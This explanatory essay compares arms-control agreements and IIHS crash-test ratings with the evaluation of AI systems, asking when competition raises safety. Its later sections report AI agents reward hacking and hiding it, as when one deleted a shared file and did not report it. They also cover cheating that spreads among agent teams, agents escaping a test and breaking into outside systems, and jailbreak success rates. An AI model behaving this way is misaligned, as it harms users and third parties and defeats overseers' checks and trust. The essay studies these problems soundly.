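| | Missiles with MIRVs | Poison gas |
|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | High for both superpowers | Low against protected troops, high against others |
| Verification | Possible through flight tests at first, later only with inspections | Large attacks are hard to hide, but small stocks are easy to hide |
| Amount built | Thousands of warheads | More than 72,000 tonnes declared |
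| Which side was ahead | The United States, until the mid-1970s | Germany in nerve agents, without knowing it |
| Strongest limit achieved | A ban on land-based MIRVs that never took effect | A ban on possession, with destruction of declared stocks |

Military usefulness seems to have mattered most. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and the first use of lethal chemical weapons, which added little to a nuclear arsenal. That same month he sent his delegation to the first SALT meeting without permission to raise a ban on MIRVs, which multiplied the number of warheads the arsenal could deliver. By 1993 chemical weapons were an expensive burden for both countries with large stockpiles, and those countries had more to fear from smaller ones acquiring them.

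The American lead in MIRVs made the first limit on them harder to reach, because the two sides wanted a ban to start from different points. The missiles remained for decades, although the lead lasted only a few years.

Verification matters more when countries give up weapons they have already built than when they first accept a limit. A country that has built a weapon must destroy something valuable, and it will hesitate unless it can see its rivals doing the same. New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention both relied on inspectors to provide that assurance. Verification doesn't explain why countries first accept a limit, since the United States could have monitored a test ban in 1969 but chose not to offer one, and the Geneva Protocol had no inspectors.

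Larger stockpiles took longer to destroy, but they could still be destroyed. Heavy use of gas also did not rule out a later limit. Governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol seven years after the First World War, in which gas caused more than a million casualties, and that experience was one reason they wanted it. Destroying the last declared stocks took another 98 years.

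## Car crash tests and the market for safer products

Carmakers have spent decades making their cars safer than the law requires, partly because outsiders crash new cars and publish the results. In the United States, the government awards each tested model up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, rates models good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A carmaker can legally sell a car that IIHS rates poor, so the institute's ratings work by making carmakers compete on safety. They are probably the best-documented example of such a race to the top.

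Buyers can't see how a car will behave in a crash, but crash-test ratings let them compare models. Those who care about safety choose cars with better ratings, and other makers redesign theirs to compete. Eventually nearly every model passes, the rating no longer helps buyers choose, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has to find a harder test.

By 2012, almost every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, introduced in 1995, in which 40% of a car's front hits a barrier that crumples. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, in which only the front corner hits something, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

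### The 2012 test

In the small-overlap test, the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact often misses the strong beams that would absorb most of the energy, so the passenger compartment has to withstand it. Engineers measure how far the compartment caves in. They also use a dummy the size of an average man to estimate how badly a driver would be hurt and to assess how well the seat belt and airbags control the driver's movement.

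IIHS published the first results on 14 August 2012. Claims Journal (2012) listed the ratings of the 11 luxury cars it had tested:

| Rating | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | Acura TL, Volvo S60 |
| Acceptable | Infiniti G |
| Marginal | Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ, Volkswagen CC |
| Poor | Audi A4, Lexus ES 350, Lexus IS 250/350, Mercedes-Benz C-Class |

Price and reputation were poor predictors of a car's crash test result. So was the manufacturer, since one Acura was rated good and another marginal.

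Two weeks later, IIHS surveyed Volvo's American dealers by telephone. Of the 206 who took part, 49% said more customers were asking about the S60, and 1% said fewer were. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reported that S60 sales were 41% higher in the week after the announcement than in the week before. But the week before had been slow, and the rise was only 16% compared with the week before that. The S60's share of all Volvo sales, a steadier measure, rose from 30% to 39% over those weeks. IIHS had an interest in showing that its tests influence buyers, and such a short survey can't show whether the effect lasted.

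Carmakers changed their designs anyway. When the programme began, about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Michigan Public (2014) reported that in July 2014 IIHS still rated four small cars poor, including the Nissan Leaf and the Mazda 5. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Often the maker only had to use a stronger material in the passenger compartment or make a part a few millimetres thicker. By March 2023, almost every vehicle tested earned a good rating.

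Each safety improvement added to the pressure for more. Carmakers could easily tolerate a poor rating in August 2012, when Mercedes and Audi had one too, but each redesigned car made the remaining poor ratings stand out more. The gains also lasted. In 2016 IIHS reported that no vehicle had scored below good on the older frontal test for more than four years.

### What the ratings did for drivers

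Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared the ratings with driver deaths in police-reported frontal crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for vehicles rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant.

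Crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, the kind the test imitates, so the analysis covers all frontal crashes and probably understates the benefit in small-overlap ones. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and accounted for the whole 12% difference, the risk of death in them fell by almost half. However, the adjustments leave out seat-belt use and speed, so part of the difference may come from the habits of people who buy well-rated cars.

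Studies of older IIHS tests found larger differences, but for narrower types of crash. Cicchino cites Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), which found a 74% reduction in the odds of a driver's death in head-on collisions for cars rated good rather than poor. Farmer also found that the pattern held less well in some groups of vehicles. For crashes into the driver's side, the corresponding reduction was 70% among vehicles with side airbags, according to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011).

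### The side nobody tested

In 2016 IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, only one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's driver side had been rated poor in 2013, and Toyota had raised that rating to good with a 2015 redesign, according to Torque News. But on the passenger side, the compartment caved in 13 inches further than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

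IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The difference between the two sides is good evidence that the test caused the redesigns, because a general advance in engineering would have strengthened both.

The RAV4 did well on both sides in the older frontal test. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and in countries that drive on the left, testers crash the right side, where the driver sits. Foreign tests had therefore protected American passengers, much as California's rules on car exhaust led carmakers to build cleaner cars for other states. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides.

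A rating of how well a car protects its own occupants doesn't measure the danger to the people it hits. Suppose a 2,400 kg SUV and a 1,200 kg car, each travelling at 40 mph, collide head-on and stick together. Momentum is conserved, so the wreck moves in the SUV's direction at (2,400 × 40 − 1,200 × 40) ÷ 3,600, or about 13 mph. The SUV's velocity has changed by 27 mph and the car's by 53 mph. If both had weighed the same, each would have changed by 40 mph. The SUV's extra weight makes the crash gentler for its buyer and more violent for the other driver, who had no say in the purchase.

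Testers can also rate how well a car protects people outside it. IIHS began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019 and soon made it a requirement for its safety awards. Carmakers that want an award now have to protect pedestrians, even if their customers care only about their own safety. Insurers have a reason to support this, because they pay when their customers injure someone.

### Four conditions

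The history of crash ratings suggests four conditions under which competition raises safety standards:

1. Someone can measure safety. A laboratory can repeat the same crash with every car, and the results predict deaths on the road.
2. The buyer bears the harm. Drivers who choose a weak car risk their own lives.
3. An independent body does the testing. IIHS doesn't sell cars, and it can test a model without the maker's permission.
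4. The results are public and simple enough to use. A buyer can compare four grades without understanding how engineers measured them.

AI meets each of these conditions only in part. Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it", and noted that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. Testers also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Some told Axios they now get far less time to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

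Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, which include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can protect the public while a company repairs a dangerous flaw, but a company that controls the delay also has some control over what buyers know when they choose. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

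Published findings have had less visible effect on AI developers than on carmakers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, but buyers can't tell which companies did.

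### How often AI agents cheat

The closest AI equivalent to a crash rating is a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It shows how AI models behave on 17 safety tests. One measures reward hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent reward hacks when it fools the check on its work or breaks a rule instead of doing the job properly. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

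Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces or other environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

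| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

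The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked first. Nothing suggests that these ties influenced the scores, but IIHS has no such ties to carmakers.

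Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker is too new to show whether customers will reward lower rates. A shift in sales towards the better-rated product soon after publication, like the one Volvo's dealers reported, would be convincing evidence. The rush to download Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that some consumers will switch on principle, but not that they compare test results.

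Customers do have a reason to care about safety. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier judged that 17% involved a significant loss and 3% severe harm. The complaints show that much of the harm falls on the person who chose the product, but not how common the problem is, because nobody has verified them and people post about failures more often than about successes.

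Developers seem to have reduced cheating before the tracker existed. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and none of Google's Gemini 4 models exceeded 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But progress hasn't been steady. In tests of hacking skills that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Those tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

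Like the driver-side crash test, Gray Swan's single score per model may be incomplete. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating spreads between them. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If buyers chose models by their single-agent scores, developers could improve those scores without changing how agents behave in teams.

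### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts judges each company's risk assessments, safety framework, governance and other practices. The table gives the three leading companies' overall grades and scores, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
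|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The leaders' grades rose during the first year, then stopped rising. The institute has changed its criteria between editions, so the early gains may partly reflect those changes, and the tiny declines in 2026 mean little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

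Companies have responded somewhat to the index. Five leading ones answered its survey for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, described as a first. Meta, which failed in 2024, ranked fourth by July 2026. But answering a survey takes little effort, and the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those were the four highest-ranked companies, so a company could weaken that commitment and still rank above most of its rivals.

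### Whether customers pay for alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has already made AI safer. He says the pressure to release new models gives companies a strong incentive to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that draws a model into long, realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or other misbehaviour. A second model scores the result, which gives engineers a number to improve. Rinehart reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI misbehaved much less by this measure over 2025, even as they became more capable.

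This argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that people learn what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier, so a company that stops building also stops learning what is safe. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue in much more capable models. He also treats xAI as an exception. Since xAI faced the same competition, competition alone can't explain the other companies' progress.

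The main objection is that customers pay for reliability and obedience, but not for protecting strangers from rare disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per customer a year and prevents $30 of expected harm, of which $6 would fall on the customer. The safeguard is worth three times its cost, but a self-interested customer would pay at most $6 for it, so a company guided only by sales would leave it out. Rare disasters are also hard to test for. A model that caused a disaster once in 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of completing 125 test runs without causing one.

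The falling rates of cheating by AI models support Rinehart's argument, because cheating annoys paying customers. Reducing it may also protect other people. According to Faisal, Anthropic's researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Several events in 2026 support the objection. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the victims had chosen to take that risk. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters switched off, attempted attacks on outsiders in simulations more often than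 OpenAI's earlier models had (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

But companies have also accepted costs to protect people who aren't their customers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after those incidents to improve safety. They also pay for safeguards against biological weapons, which few customers would miss. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past those safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. Demand from buyers is unlikely to explain either effort. Better explanations are public alarm, fear of regulation and public commitments like the one Holden Karnofsky credited for Anthropic's biological safeguards.

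The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows a similar divide between subjects. The best grade for sharing information was B+, and no company failed. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent catastrophe from very powerful AI, was D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Lack of demand may not be the only reason. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. Even a customer willing to pay for protection against that risk would struggle to tell which company offered it.
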